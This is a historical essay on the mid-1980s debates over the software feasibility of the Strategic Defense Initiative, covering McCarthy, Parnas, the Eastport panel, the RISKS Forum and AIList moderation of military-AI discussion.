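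McCarthy seems never to have published the draft. He wrote it as "we", so he may have wanted others to sign. On 16 August he told readers of a Stanford bulletin board that he had decided not to use his award lecture at IJCAI to make his point, but might hand out a statement at his press conference there. In his *Statement on SDI for RISKS* (1985), dated 12 September, he said he had made the point at the press conference, where reporters asked one question about it, and in letters to three members of Congress. He mentioned no published statement. The September text appeared in the RISKS Forum, which carried much of the argument over SDI, but it was milder than the draft and left out the accusation against his colleagues.

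Parnas answered McCarthy's August messages before he saw any of this. He wrote in the RISKS Forum's *RISKS-1.2* (1985) that McCarthy was criticising a paper he had not read. Parnas said he had taken "a much weaker and safer position", that programmers could not know they had debugged the program, and had never argued that they could not write and debug it. McCarthy was right that no theorem limits the size of a correct program, but Parnas's argument did not depend on such a theorem.

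McCarthy had also admitted on the bulletin board that he was "not familiar with the literature on software engineering". This matters because he and Parnas disagreed about what computer science contained. McCarthy looked for mathematical principles and found none that forbade the program, while Parnas also counted what engineers had learned from building large systems. Peter Karp, who was also at Stanford, wrote on the same bulletin board that since theory could not settle the matter either way, professionals should judge from their experience how likely success was, and that they were among the best people to ask.

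McCarthy's telephone example makes it hard for him to reject that reply. If AT&T's success with its program is evidence that programmers can build SDI, then experience counts as evidence, and Parnas had far more experience with military real-time software. The example had other weaknesses. When Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice president at Bell Laboratories, compared SDI to the telephone network before a Senate subcommittee in December, Parnas objected that the network had been in heavy use for years and that no enemy was trying to make it fail (Gordon, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*, New York Times, 1985). Barry Shein of Boston University, writing in the Arms-Discussion Digest (1985), recalled a friend at Bell who told funny stories about the system's failures. A caller in Manhattan who lost his connection simply dialled again, unaware that 25,000 other calls had been lost too. In the same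 issue Henry Spencer of the University of Toronto, answering a different message, called the telephone system far more complex than anything else people had built, though he did not claim that the experience would carry over to SDI.

When McCarthy called the controversy political, he denied that the critics were speaking as computer scientists, much as he had when he called Weizenbaum's book "new left" nine years earlier. The charge of partisanship is hard to sustain against Parnas, who had worked for the Navy. McCarthy also had his own preference, writing in September that SDI should be done if it could be, and that even partial protection was good. Parnas, too, separated politics from technical argument, keeping it out of his essays so that readers would take him as an engineer.

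### The Eastport panel's looser design

The panel that Parnas left called itself the Eastport Study Group. Danny Cohen of the University of Southern California chaired it, and its members included Charles Seitz of Caltech, Richard Lipton of Princeton and Alan Smith of Berkeley. It met for 17 days in the summer of 1985. On 13 August Jim Horning, a computer scientist at Digital Equipment Corporation, spent a day with the members at their invitation and described it in the RISKS Forum. He found neither "crazies" nor "charlatans". The members accepted Parnas's view that existing techniques could not produce the software in the original plan, and that AI, automatic programming and proofs together would not change this. They wanted to know whether they could change the problem into one that could be solved.

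The original plan came from the Fletcher Report, a 1984 Pentagon study. It described an ideal defence in which every sensor and weapon had all the relevant information, including the track of every object in the sky, but warned against copying this design. According to the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), the contractors who worked on SDI's architecture copied it anyway. They chose the sensors and weapons first and treated battle management as an accessory that would take less than five per cent of the cost. The group judged that such designs were unlikely to be built successfully, because they demanded excessively complicated software and could not be tested adequately.

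The panel proposed designing the software and the defence together and giving up most of the coordination. Satellites would form small battle groups, whose membership would change as the satellites moved. Each group would share detailed information internally and pass only summaries upwards. Central command would keep authority over the whole system, but groups would not have to agree about every target, and a platform that lost contact could carry on alone. The panel found that tight coordination, which stops two weapons from firing at the same missile, improved performance by only about 20 per cent. Such coordination was also a source of many of the testing and reliability problems.

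On this basis the members concluded that the software was feasible with technology that engineers could develop "within the next several years". They wrote that all useful software of that size contains errors, so designers had to keep errors out of the critical parts and make the system tolerate the rest. They told SDI's managers not to expect a "magic bullet" from AI, automatic programming or program verification.

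Whether a loss of 20 per cent is small depends on what the defence is for. Suppose uncoordinated platforms stop 75 per cent of 5,000 warheads and coordination raises this by a fifth, to 90 per cent. The number that get through falls from 1,250 to 500. To a Soviet general planning an attack on missile silos, either defence is a serious nuisance. For people living in the cities, coordination would prevent 750 nuclear explosions. The panel was thinking of the general. It expected early deployments to make an attacker less certain of success, but not to be near-perfect. Horning had heard one member argue that the system did not have to work at all, so long as it was a credible deterrent. The panel had therefore answered a different question from the one Parnas took from Reagan's speech.

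The panel's case for testing, which Parnas had called impossible, was stronger. The members noted that nobody had ever tested the whole American missile force either. If one type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 trials, planners expect about 80 hits from every 100 missiles, because one missile's failure does not normally cause another's. If the defence consisted of loosely connected platforms, its builders could test a few and infer how the rest would behave, provided the platforms failed independently.

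### Moore's calculation

Martin Moore, a software analyst with RCA at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, had already made that assumption in the RISKS Forum. He had written most of the central software for the system at Cape Canaveral that destroys rockets when they stray towards populated areas. He pointed out that nobody could test it fully without deliberately blowing up a rocket, yet people relied on it. He also worried that if the best engineers avoided SDI as impossible, second-rate engineers would build it. His comparison has the same weakness as the one with the telephone network, because a stray rocket does not try to deceive the people tracking it.

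In his estimate of SDI's reliability, which Neumann dated to 8 September 1985 in his index to the forum, Moore assumed that platforms fail independently. Lin objected that the failure of one platform made the failure of others more likely, and Moore agreed. He gave the example of a new Soviet method for hiding missiles, which might have little chance of working but would probably fool many platforms if it fooled one. Moore's new table appeared on 12 September in the RISKS Forum's *RISKS-1.10* (1985).

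Moore imagined 100 platforms, one of which has failed for a reason that might affect the others. He then chose a probability that the same cause disables any other platform. If it is 70 per cent, each of the remaining 99 has a 30 per cent chance of responding correctly, and an average of 29.7 respond. He put the chance that at least 30 respond at 51.16 per cent, and the chance that at least 35 do at 14.65 per cent.

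Moore did not print a formula, but his figures fit the binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin. The chance that exactly *j* of the 99 platforms respond is C(99, *j*) × 0.3^*j* × 0.7^(99 − *j*), where C(99, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* platforms from 99. Adding the results for every *j* from 30 to 99 gives the 51 per cent. His column for platforms with an even chance of responding confirms the method, because 50 or more responses out of 99 are then exactly as likely as 49 or fewer, and his entry is 0.5000.

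The formula assumes that once the first platform has failed, the other 99 fail or survive independently, which is a strange assumption for a fault they share. If they all run the same program and the enemy has found a decoy that defeats it, they will probably all fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 70 per cent chance that every other platform fails and a 30 per cent chance that they all work. Each platform still has a 70 per cent chance of failing, as in Moore's example, but the results are very different.

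| Platforms that respond correctly | Moore's figures, separate chances | All 99 fail or work together |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20 | 98.96% | 30% |
| At least 30 | 51.16% | 30% |
| At least 35 | 14.65% | 30% |
| At least 40 | 1.76% | 30% |
| None | almost 0% | 70% |

Both columns average 29.7 platforms. A planner who needed 20 would feel safe with Moore's figures, but if the platforms failed together, the chance of having no defence at all would be 70 per cent.

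Moore's percentages applied only if a shared failure happened, and he wrote "I haven't a clue" about how likely that was compared with ordinary breakdowns. The 70 per cent was only an example, and the calculation does not show how many platforms a real attack would require. A test programme could supply some of these numbers for faults that the testers thought of, but nobody in 1985 could have supplied any for a trick that the Soviet Union kept secret until the day of an attack. Moore's table identified the number on which the panel's design depended, which nobody had estimated, but it did not refute the design, which would be easier to test against ordinary breakdowns.

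### The debates at MIT and Stanford

A software engineering conference in London scheduled a panel on the question for 30 August, with Parnas and Frederick Brooks as panellists, who were told to keep strictly to software engineering. In the autumn, CPSR sponsored a public debate at MIT titled "Star Wars: Can the Computing Requirements Be Met?" Parnas and Weizenbaum spoke against the proposition, and Cohen and Seitz for it. The national press, including the New York Times, reported the debate. Bowyer (2002), in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, described it from a video recording that he used to teach students about software on which lives depend.

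The moderator, Michael Dertouzos of MIT, opened by explaining what SDI had to do. When he said that planners wanted it to maintain "a consistent distributed database" of missile tracks, some of the audience laughed, because they knew how hard it is for computers in different places to keep identical records up to date, even when they aren't under attack. The Eastport panel had dropped that requirement because of this difficulty.

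Parnas's standard for trust was the confidence a driver has that his car will start when he turns the key. He argued that SDI could never meet it, whatever the program's size. Cohen cited the space shuttle as a large program that worked, and Parnas answered that NASA could postpone a launch, but the president could not telephone the Soviet Union to postpone a war. Seitz defended the panel's approach, arguing that engineers understood hierarchies well and that a system built from separate modules would be easier to make reliable.

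Bowyer reduced the exchange to Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it", and judged that Seitz had not refuted Parnas. This seems a fair verdict on the evening. It is less fair to the panel, whose written report did answer the objection about testing, though its answer relied on failures being independent. Bowyer also noticed that Parnas went beyond software at times, arguing that SDI would leave the United States weaker. Weizenbaum's main objection, in the account McCarthy gave in September, was that SDI was a technological solution to a problem people should solve morally. McCarthy replied that people had made moral progress mostly where they could turn a moral problem into a technical one, and gave contraception as an example.

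In early December, Parnas told the Senate subcommittee that software for a defensive system could suffer "catastrophic" failure, and that his criticism covered decentralised as well as centralised designs. Buchsbaum said that a large system could compensate for its errors. According to Gordon, Cohen suggested to the senators that critics now stressed software because progress in sensors and other technologies had undercut their earlier objections.

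Stanford held its debate on 19 December. The account in the Arms-Discussion Digest comes from Dave Caulkins of CPSR, who warned readers that it might contain bias and error. McCarthy made some opening remarks and doubted that the evening would have much technical content. The moderator, Caltech president Marvin Goldberger, said that before asking "Can it work?" the speakers should define "can", "it" and "work".

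Major Simon Worden, an adviser to the head of SDI, mostly discussed strategy and cost. He said a Soviet warhead cost $20 million to $30 million to deploy, that countermeasures would raise this to about $100 million, and that defence might be ten times cheaper than offence. He thought battle management was feasible if the elements of the system were independent. Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM who advised the Pentagon, explained how the Soviet Union could confuse the sensors. It could fire old rockets as decoys, make its real missiles behave like the decoys, and put real warheads on a few of the old rockets so that the defenders could not ignore any rocket. His examples supported Parnas's claim that the enemy would decide what the software had to recognise.

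Lipton, a former student of Parnas's, agreed with many of Parnas's criticisms of the Fletcher Report and proposed doing without a management system. Each platform would have its own sensors, weapons and computers and would decide for itself, treating messages from other platforms as advice. Different companies could write the software, and Lipton said that the defence could survive even if the KGB wrote one version. This was the best answer anyone gave to the problem in Moore's table, because platforms with different programs are less likely to share a fault. Programmers at different companies could still all fail to anticipate the same decoy.

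Parnas replied that Lipton's collection of platforms was still a system, and that the defence would need to combine information from all of them to tell warheads from decoys. He added that planners who multiplied the success rates of several layers of defence were assuming that the layers failed independently, which nobody had shown. He also predicted that Americans would not trust the software and would keep their missiles, while the Soviet Union would have to assume that it worked and would respond in ways that harmed the United States. Like the Star Wars pledge, this prediction combined a claim about engineering with a claim about Soviet behaviour, on which Parnas had no special authority.

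Lipton cited the American banking system as a network of independent parts that nobody had tested as a whole. Parnas told a story about a fraudulent cheque for $38,000 that carried one bank's name and another's magnetic code. It travelled back and forth between the two banks until the thief was long gone. Lipton answered that the banking system had not collapsed. The story supports both arguments, because banks can absorb a few errors of that size, but the thief succeeded by finding a case the programmers had overlooked.

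In reply to a written question from the Stanford audience, Parnas conceded that people would probably have time to make the overall decision to fire. His essays had sounded more doubtful on this point. Much of the discussion dealt with weapons that would be launched into space only after an attack had begun. Garwin thought faster Soviet rockets would defeat these weapons.

Two years later, McCarthy was preparing for another debate about SDI. In his notes, *sdi debate* (1987), he wrote that critics had refuted the proposals before anyone made them, and that the system needed neither AI nor automatic verification, although both might help. He also asked how many of the delays, disasters and cost overruns in large projects come from programming difficulties. Someone could study this objectively, he wrote, "but neither side seems inclined to do so".

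## The RISKS Forum and the arms-control mailing list

Much of the argument over SDI's software took place on the RISKS Forum, which may itself have grown out of a dispute over SDI. According to Garfinkel's 1993 Wired profile of Peter Neumann, *The Dean of Disaster*, some members of ACM's Council wanted the association to condemn SDI publicly as too risky, but the rest did not like the idea. As a compromise, ACM's president, Adele Goldberg, asked Neumann to head the association's Committee on Computers and Public Policy and to create a public forum on the dangers of computers. Neumann told Garfinkel that an online group "seemed like the most effective way to do that".

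Garfinkel was writing eight years later and did not name the members who had wanted a statement. Peter Denning, who sat on the Council that approved the forum, did not mention SDI when he recalled the decision in the tenth-anniversary issue of the forum's RISKS Digest (1995). He remembered hoping that a single forum would bring some order to chaotic discussions of computer risks, and fearing that a few people would monopolise it or that interest would die out in a couple of years. Both accounts can be true. If Garfinkel's is, the Council settled a dispute over taking a position by offering a place to talk, as ACM's conference organisers had done with their panels in 1970. In his account, the members who lost were calling SDI too risky, which is mainly a reliability objection, and nobody asked ACM to say that SDI would be wrong even if it worked.

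### The charter and the rules

*Complex Systems Break in Complex Ways* quotes the statement of purpose that Neumann published in the forum's first issue, on 1 August 1985. The forum would deal with risks to the public in the use of computers, and would therefore ask whether systems could meet "critical requirements" for human safety, reliability, fault tolerance, security, privacy, integrity and guaranteed service. Most of these are properties that a system has or lacks, so the obvious way to raise a concern was to name something a system might fail to do. Privacy fits less well, since a system for tracking people can destroy it by working as intended. Neumann also promised discussion of "the implications of using computer systems in highly critical environments", a phrase broad enough to cover either kind of objection to SDI.

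The early issues had no rules for contributors in their headings, but by March 1987 Neumann was printing some at the top of the RISKS Digest (1987). Contributions were to be "relevant, sound, in good taste, objective, coherent, concise, nonrepetitious", and he added that diversity was welcome. The list's standing description, which the MIT user tytso (1987) passed on to local readers that June in *Reason for this meeting*, was more direct about politics. It asked contributors to avoid "overt political statements, personal attacks, flames, etc.", without defining an overt political statement, and warned that Neumann would reject inappropriate submissions.

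### What Neumann printed and what he left out

In the second issue of the RISKS Forum, on 28 August 1985, Neumann, the moderator, explained much of his reasoning in square-bracketed replies inside other people's messages. Bob Carter of Rutgers University complained that the forum covered too much. ARMS-D had already discussed Star Wars (SDI) constructively, and the moderators of two other lists, HUMAN-NETS and POLI-SCI, were sending all debate about it there. Carter suggested that Neumann do the same and concentrate on serious failures of hardware and software, which no other list covered directly. He expected lawsuits over bad programming and thought every well-paid computer professional would need to know how to avoid them.

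Neumann agreed "to some extent". But he answered that the ARPANET alone had hundreds of bulletin boards, that nobody could read all the interesting ones, and that people on other networks were at a huge disadvantage. He would not simply copy other lists, but "some duplication seems tolerable", and he would put it at the end of each issue, where readers could skip it. He then printed ARMS-D's description for anyone who wanted to subscribe.

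Neumann kept to this in the same issue, where the items on SDI and nuclear war came last, mostly below a banner of asterisks. Several had not been written for RISKS. Martin Moore's message about testing came from the Soft-Eng Digest, the software engineering list. Neumann took the exchange between John McCarthy and Peter Karp from a Stanford bulletin board, and noted that McCarthy had not addressed his messages to RISKS. He left out the message that had started the exchange because it "seemed like total gibberish". He did print a letter that would probably have broken the later rule about good taste. In it, Gary Martins, who worked for a software company, told McCarthy that IJCAI was largely a forum for "hucksters and crackpots".

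When Neumann cut material, it was usually because of its length. CPSR's chapter in Madison, Wisconsin, offered a paper on computer unreliability and nuclear war, and he printed its section headings and told readers where to get a copy. He also cut more political material, from a lawsuit by Clifford Johnson, a computer professional from London. Johnson had sued the US Secretary of Defense in February 1984, with CPSR's advice and endorsement, after cruise missiles were deployed in his home town. He argued that if the armed forces were ready to launch nuclear missiles on an electronic warning, Congress had in effect lost its constitutional power to declare war. He complained that a computer error could start a war by accident and that the response time was too short for anyone to use competent judgement. Neumann reprinted the first count of the complaint in full but omitted the transcript of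 the appeal hearing as too long, and presumed that readers would find it in ARMS-D.

Neumann expressed his own opinion of SDI indirectly. When Carter objected to a joke item about a jealous computer that electrocuted its builder, Neumann replied that anyone who believed an AI program could write many million lines of correct code "might as well believe" in the jealous computer. He did not name SDI, but the project needed ten million lines of code, and one of its officials had proposed that AI should write them.

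He expected complaints of bias and told readers that if one side was missing, "you must help to restore the balance". McCarthy (1985) tried to do so in a message of 7 September, *The risks of not using some technology*. He imagined a murderer whom police stop for a traffic offence and release because civil-liberties objections have delayed the linking of their databases. The murderer then kills several more people, and nobody blames the missing computer link. McCarthy asked whether a group that sued to delay a computer system would be liable if someone died because of the delay. He complained that too many computer people thought social responsibility consisted "solely of imagining risks", and he expected his question to be ignored. The next issue opened with contributions from four writers, including Parnas, under the heading "Risks of omission".

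Dave Brandin, a colleague at SRI, made the same complaint more kindly and suggested a call for good news. Neumann answered in the RISKS Digest's *RISKS-1.6* (1985). That day's newspaper had praised a program that missed fewer cases of heart disease than before, and he pointed out that doctors who therefore trusted it more might be hurt more by the cases it still missed. He agreed that the forum should report successes and gave the space shuttle project as an example, though it had also had very visible problems.

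### Counting the items on SDI

Neumann's index to the first volume lists the headings of every issue, which allows a rough count. Issues 1 to 20, published between 1 August and 8 October 1985, have 110 headings, of which 23, about one in five, concern SDI. Twenty have SDI or missile defence in the title, and Parnas's comments on Weizenbaum in issue 6 are clearly about SDI. The other two, a reply by Weizenbaum to McCarthy and some "ruminations on an ideal defense system", probably are too. Issue 2 has eight contributions under a single heading, so counting them separately raises the SDI total to 30.

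The table groups the 30 contributions by the kind of objection, if any, each writer made to SDI. The sorting is based on the full messages for issues 2, 6 and 10, and on the headings or other people's replies for the other issues.

| Kind of contribution | Number | Writers, with issue numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability objection | 8 | Items on Parnas and by Lin (1); Horning, Karp, Parnas (2); Parnas (6); Lin (8); Shore (10) |
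| Purpose objection | 4 | Weizenbaum (5, 7); Mogul (9); Gopal (14) |
| Reply to critics, or estimate of reliability | 5 | Moore (2, 7, 10); McCarthy (2, 10) |
| Notice, report, query, or no stand on SDI | 6 | Martins, Parmenter, a conference panel (2); Weiss, Schuler (15); a debate announcement (17) |
| Heading too vague to sort | 7 | Schuler (9); Crummer, Mashey, Lin (11); Weizenbaum (12); Estell (14); Anderson (16) |

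Reliability objections outnumber purpose objections eight to four, but if all seven vague headings were purpose objections, those would lead eleven to eight. It is safer to conclude that Neumann printed purpose objections freely in the forum's first weeks. One example is Jeffrey Mogul's "Why I'm against even a reliable SDI". Gopal's "SDI, feasibility is irrelevant" is a slightly less certain example, since a supporter of SDI could have written it.

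A count of this kind has a large gap because it covers only the messages Neumann printed. Messages he rejected, or that people decided not to send, usually leave no trace.

### What became of Weizenbaum's objection

Weizenbaum's messages best show how the forum handled objections to a project's purpose, because others answered them at length. By McCarthy's account, Weizenbaum held that SDI was a technological answer to a moral problem. Parnas replied in issue 6 that there was "a great deal of truth and wisdom" in this, but that Weizenbaum had missed why SDI would feed the arms race. Parnas saw nothing wrong with SDI's stated goal, and wrote that everyone should want every city to have an impenetrable shield. SDI was dangerous, he wrote, because it would never produce one. He thought supporters of armament and of disarmament could agree on that.

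John Shore questioned the principle that nobody should build a defence if an attacker can get around it. In issue 10 of the RISKS Forum he asked whether police officers should give up bullet-proof vests because a criminal might stab them from behind. He thought it more useful to compare the cost of the defence with the cost of evading it. An enemy who wanted to set off a few bombs could evade SDI cheaply, so Weizenbaum was probably right about that case, but one who wanted to destroy the whole country, missiles included, could not do so cheaply if SDI worked. Shore doubted that it would, and added that nobody could establish that it did.

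So Parnas and Shore both moved Weizenbaum's objection back to whether the system would work. Neumann did not ask them to. They subscribed to a list about computer failures, and this was the part of the question they knew. In the same issue as Shore, Neumann printed a message from McCarthy, who repeated that programmers could write the software but also argued about strategy. McCarthy answered the claim that the Soviet Union might attack before the United States could deploy a defence by saying that each side had faced that temptation with every new weapon and had never come close to giving in.

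No headings mentioned SDI in October. It returned on 19 November with an item on the MIT debate, and appeared in every issue from 1 to 13 January 1986. Most of the January headings on SDI were about testing, keeping a human in the loop and whether battle stations could act independently, though Michael Scott's heading linked "certifiable reliability" to the purpose of SDI. The 9 January issue had the heading "Ad-hominem SDI discussion", with comments from Mike McLaughlin and Neumann. Rules about objectivity and personal attacks may partly be a response to that month's discussion. On 28 January the space shuttle Challenger broke up after launch. The next few issues were mostly about the accident and included a long message from Moore on the shuttle's destruct system.

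### ARMS-D

ARMS-D, the Arms-Discussion Digest, was for "discussion of arms control and weapon system issues", according to the description Neumann printed. Harold Ancell moderated it in 1985 from a computer at MIT and usually sent out two issues a week. The description contained nothing about objectivity, taste or political statements. Three years earlier, MIT had warned newcomers in a guide that political mail on the ARPANET was illegal, yet this openly political list ran from an MIT computer and Neumann advertised it from SRI.

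Both digests also reached Usenet, a separate network of discussion groups. ARMS-D's name there, mod.politics.arms-d, placed it under politics, while the RISKS Digest's *RISKS-3.81 DIGEST* (1986) went out as mod.risks.

In the Arms-Discussion Digest of 22 December 1985, Dave Caulkins of CPSR reported on the Stanford debate. Major Worden of the SDI office said the system should be deployed only if it was stable in a crisis and led to fewer nuclear weapons. It also had to cost less per warhead destroyed than the Soviet Union would spend on countermeasures or new missiles, and to survive both component failures and direct attack. Richard Garwin instead proposed a treaty cutting each side to 1,000 warheads, when the Americans had about 11,000 and the Soviets about 9,000, along with $1.5 billion a year for research on missile defence. Worden said the United States would welcome a Soviet SDI if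 the two countries coordinated their work.

Discussion of the same evening was narrower on RISKS. Herbert Lin wrote there on 1 January under the heading "Lipton and SDI", and he and Jim McGrath then argued over independent battle stations and testing. In the December issue of ARMS-D, in a thread called "Better Dead...", a man apologized to Lin for mistakenly attributing a quotation to him. Henry Spencer wrote about the complexity of the telephone system in ARMS-D and about multiple redundancy in RISKS, and either message would have suited the other list. The difference between the lists was smaller for people like Spencer, who were making engineering points, than for anyone who wanted to propose a treaty. These few messages are a small sample, though, and ARMS-D clearly took technical argument as well.

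In March 1987 Jon Jacky sent one message to both lists about a magazine's cover story on "smart" weapons. He distinguished weapons that a soldier guides all the way to the target, weapons that guide themselves to a target the soldier has picked, and autonomous weapons that pick their own targets. The magazine had blurred the second and third kinds. He wrote of autonomous weapons, "I have a lot of trouble with this one", and his first reason was that they were much harder to build. Neumann put the message at the end of its RISKS issue, where he had promised in 1985 to put material that duplicated other lists.

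### A home, or a filter

The forum arguably gave the social consequences of computing a place inside a technical association, and there is strong evidence that the place lasted. The first four volumes ran to 292 issues in under two years. By 1993 Neumann guessed that about 100,000 people read it, though he told Garfinkel he had no way of knowing. According to SRI International's *Risks Forum* page, every issue of *Software Engineering Notes* carried excerpts, and the *Inside Risks* column ran on the last page of *Communications of the ACM* for 216 consecutive months. The column then moved to the magazine's Viewpoints section, where it appeared three times a year.

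The other reading is that ACM admitted social consequences only after somebody had recast them as system failures. The charter and the 1987 rules support this as written policy, and Garfinkel's story supports it for the Council, but the material Neumann printed supports it much less. In November 1985 he ran in full a case against Star Wars by the Princeton physicist Philip Anderson, and Minow (1985), in *Philip W. Anderson's Case Against Star Wars*, copied it to Usenet groups on politics, physics and research the same day. In October 1987 he printed Fred Baube's defence of civil disobedience, which did not mention computers, in the RISKS Digest's *RISKS-FORUM Digest Volume 5 : Issue 51* (1987). He then closed the thread for repetition ("we have saturated on this one for now"), although he could have cited the request to avoid political statements.

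From the start, RISKS also covered harm from computers that worked as intended. Nine headings in the first twenty issues were about the health of people who worked at computer screens. Al Friend, of the Navy's Space and Naval Warfare Systems Command, quoted a government study that had found little danger from radiation. He had the impression that a major cause of stress in commercial word processing was the regimented work and the threat of dismissal for anyone who typed too few correct pages.

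On this evidence, readers did more than Neumann to steer discussion away from questions of purpose. He published an objection to a system's purpose, and the people who answered it tended to discuss whether the system would work. The written ban on overt politics may have kept other writers away, but it is now impossible to know how many.

In the 1995 anniversary issue, Raymond Turney urged the forum's readers to shift their attention from faulty aircraft software to mass data collection. Airlines, manufacturers and regulators all wanted fewer crashes, so he expected them to deal with the software whether or not computer scientists helped. He wanted the profession to resist mass data collection because the machines involved were working as designed and nobody else had the job of objecting. Those risks, he wrote, would be "increased by the normal efforts of engineers to make things work better".

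## AI conferences and the AIList, 1984 to 1987

Readers of the RISKS Forum who turned a moral objection into a question about whether a system would work were usually discussing other people's systems, but AI researchers had to ask that question about their own because their funding depended on the answer. In August 1984, at AAAI's conference in Austin, Texas, a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI" considered what would happen if the field had promised too much. AI Magazine, AAAI's quarterly, printed the discussion in 1985.

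Drew McDermott of Yale began with the unease he saw among colleagues who had been in AI for more than a few years. In his worst case, Strategic Computing would collapse when its vehicles failed to drive, and the Fifth Generation project, a Japanese government programme to build computers for AI, would go nowhere. Start-ups would fail and large firms would lose interest. Soon nobody would get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. Some people were already calling this an "AI winter". McDermott thought it unlikely, but he wanted researchers to guard against it by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

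Ornstein, Smith and Suchman of CPSR published their critique of Strategic Computing in the same year, and they doubted the same kind of machine as McDermott. They feared that the armed forces would trust it in a war, while he feared that it would fail and AI would be blamed. A vehicle that drove well and hit its targets would have ended his worry, but not that of CPSR members who thought no machine should choose whom to kill. McDermott's warning was also safer to give, because a speaker who warned colleagues against inflated expectations was trying to protect the field's budget, while critics of military programmes, as Thompson noted, put it at risk.

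Part of the forecast came true within three years. On 20 April 1987, AIList Digest (1987) reported that Lisp Machine Inc., which made specialised computers for AI programs, had filed for bankruptcy. But federal funding was still rising in 1988, according to the National Research Council's figures.

### McCarthy and the platform at IJCAI-85

IJCAI in August 1985 raised the question of whether a speaker invited to talk about AI should talk about SDI instead. In his *Statement on SDI for RISKS*, John McCarthy recalled discussing on a Stanford bulletin board whether he, "like Chris Stuart", should use the conference platform to say something about SDI. His wording doesn't make clear whether Stuart had already spoken or only planned to, or which side Stuart took.

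McCarthy had spent a month looking for a place to answer Parnas. On 14 July, two days after the New York Times reported Parnas's resignation, he wrote to a correspondent at the Livermore weapons laboratory, evidently the physicist Lowell Wood. In the message, preserved in his outgoing mail (1985), he offered to tell "any suitable forum" that no law of computer science prevents people from debugging very complicated programs. A minute later he offered to read the memoranda that Parnas had sent with his resignation.

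That evening he added that he and some colleagues at Stanford were willing to think about how to verify large programs that interact with the outside world, SDI's in particular. If Livermore was interested, he would look for more people, "concentrating solely on people who are already favorable to the SDI enterprise". Otherwise, he feared, the group might only prove that people who want to fail can find obstacles. Choosing people this way was sensible for staffing a project, but it was a poor way to find out whether the project was possible, since nobody in the group would have wanted to report that it was not. Parnas had made a similar complaint about the Eastport panel.

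McCarthy did not, in the end, consider his IJCAI lecture a suitable place to discuss SDI. He raised it at his press conference and, at the suggestion of SDI defender Robert Jastrow, in letters to Congress. This was consistent with his view that the controversy was not about computer science. But it also meant that he made his claim about computer science to reporters and politicians, who could not easily check it, rather than to a conference audience that could have argued with him.

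### A workshop notice on the AIList

Objectors had more room on moderated lists than in lecture halls, because anyone could write in and the moderator decided afterwards what to post. People also argued about weapons on comp.ai, an unmoderated Usenet group, where a November 1986 discussion of Weizenbaum and ethics ran under the heading "AI and the Arms Race". Eugene Miya (1986) posted *Re: AI and the Arms Race* from NASA's Ames Research Center in California, and four months later he joined a similar argument on AIList.

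The AIList argument began with a notice that AAAI would hold a workshop on battle management during its July conference in Seattle. Tetsuo Tomiyama, a Japanese engineer who studied computer-aided design, objected. Google Groups' archive of *mod.ai*, the Usenet copy of AIList, lists 29 threads dated from 26 March to 2 April 1987, six of which deal at least partly with military AI. The first, on 27 March, was headed "AI militarism". The next day a reader at MIT posted, under the heading "American Militarism", a shortened version of a reply he had already sent to Tomiyama.

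Phil Marks's answer to Tomiyama caused a small dispute of its own. Marks began by calling it "Very interesting" that the list should receive such a message. A reader at the Naval Research Laboratory then criticised him under the heading "ad hominem arguments", in effect asking that critics of military AI get an answer to what they had written, whoever they were.

On 30 March, Jon Jacky wrote to the list under a heading that named battle management at AAAI, the list's policy on postings, and "Militarism" (the quotation marks are his). He told Ken Laws, the moderator, that it was "fine" to have run the workshop announcement, then raised grave misgivings. Although Jacky had spent two years writing against AI in weapons, and had as much reason as anyone on the list to want such notices kept off it, the notice also informed the workshop's opponents. Had Laws refused it, the workshop would still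 have taken place, and critics would have been less likely to hear of it. Jacky could accept the notice and still criticise AAAI for holding the workshop, without asking Laws to censor anything.

### The sponsor's network

The argument for leaving the matter alone was that the Defense Department paid for the network. In *AIList Digest V5 #92*, David Smith (1987) totally agreed with "KIL's 'voice of Reason'" (KIL was Laws) and wrote that "the only reason for the existence of Arpanet is military sponsorship". Smith seems to have been repeating Laws's reasoning, perhaps in his own words.

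This is a sound defence of the notice. The ARPANET's rules allowed government business and research, and a workshop on AI for the armed forces plainly qualified. But it does not show that Tomiyama was out of order, because a reply about military research is also about government research. ARMS-D and the RISKS Forum had carried attacks on SDI over the same network for nearly two years. AIList also reached Usenet, whose sites mostly paid for their own connections, so the Defense Department did not pay for many readers' copies.

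Smith added a better argument of his own, though he admitted that he was biased by his work on the Pilot's Associate, the cockpit adviser in Strategic Computing. Military projects, he wrote, were excellent for "blowing the fluff away" and finding out which AI techniques were ready for real use. A technique from a university laboratory could look good on a projector slide, but its inventors would start "back-pedalling" when someone offered to plug it into a real application. He argued that without military projects, nobody in business would try to make several expert systems cooperate against the clock.

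This answers McDermott's worry from 1984, since hard military trials would expose inflated claims early, but not Tomiyama's, because a trial can only show whether the software works. Smith also conceded a good deal to CPSR, because if academic AI failed on real tasks as often as he suggested, a project that expected to put it into cockpits within a few years was taking a serious risk.

Another AAAI notice seems to have drawn a more familiar kind of criticism in the same week. In *Conference*, Stephen Cross (1987) announced a workshop, to be held on 14 July, on getting expert systems to respond in time for urgent tasks. Cross worked at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, and one of the five members of his organising committee came from another Air Force research centre. His examples included nuclear power plants, stock markets, hospital intensive care units and military command. The archive has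 a thread from 27 March headed "Oxymoron: Real-time Knowledge-Based Nurse/Nuclear Plant Operator", which looks like a reply to this notice or to a discussion it started.

One reader apparently doubted that an expert system could act quickly enough to be a nurse, and Tomiyama objected to a workshop on helping armies to fight. Laws printed both objections. The replies to Tomiyama were about militarism, American policy, the manners of those replying and the purpose of the list, and much less about the techniques the workshop would discuss.

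### How Laws ruled on other subjects

Laws was already dealing that week with arguments over what AIList should carry. On 30 March he announced that the list would turn away discussions of computer-aided design and manufacturing, robotics and vision. He wrote that he hated "to turn away AI-related discussions", but that these were "large enough areas", presumably large enough to support lists of their own. The policy excluded his own field, since he had done research on vision. He agreed that these subjects counted as AI, and the ruling had nothing to do with whether they were respectable.

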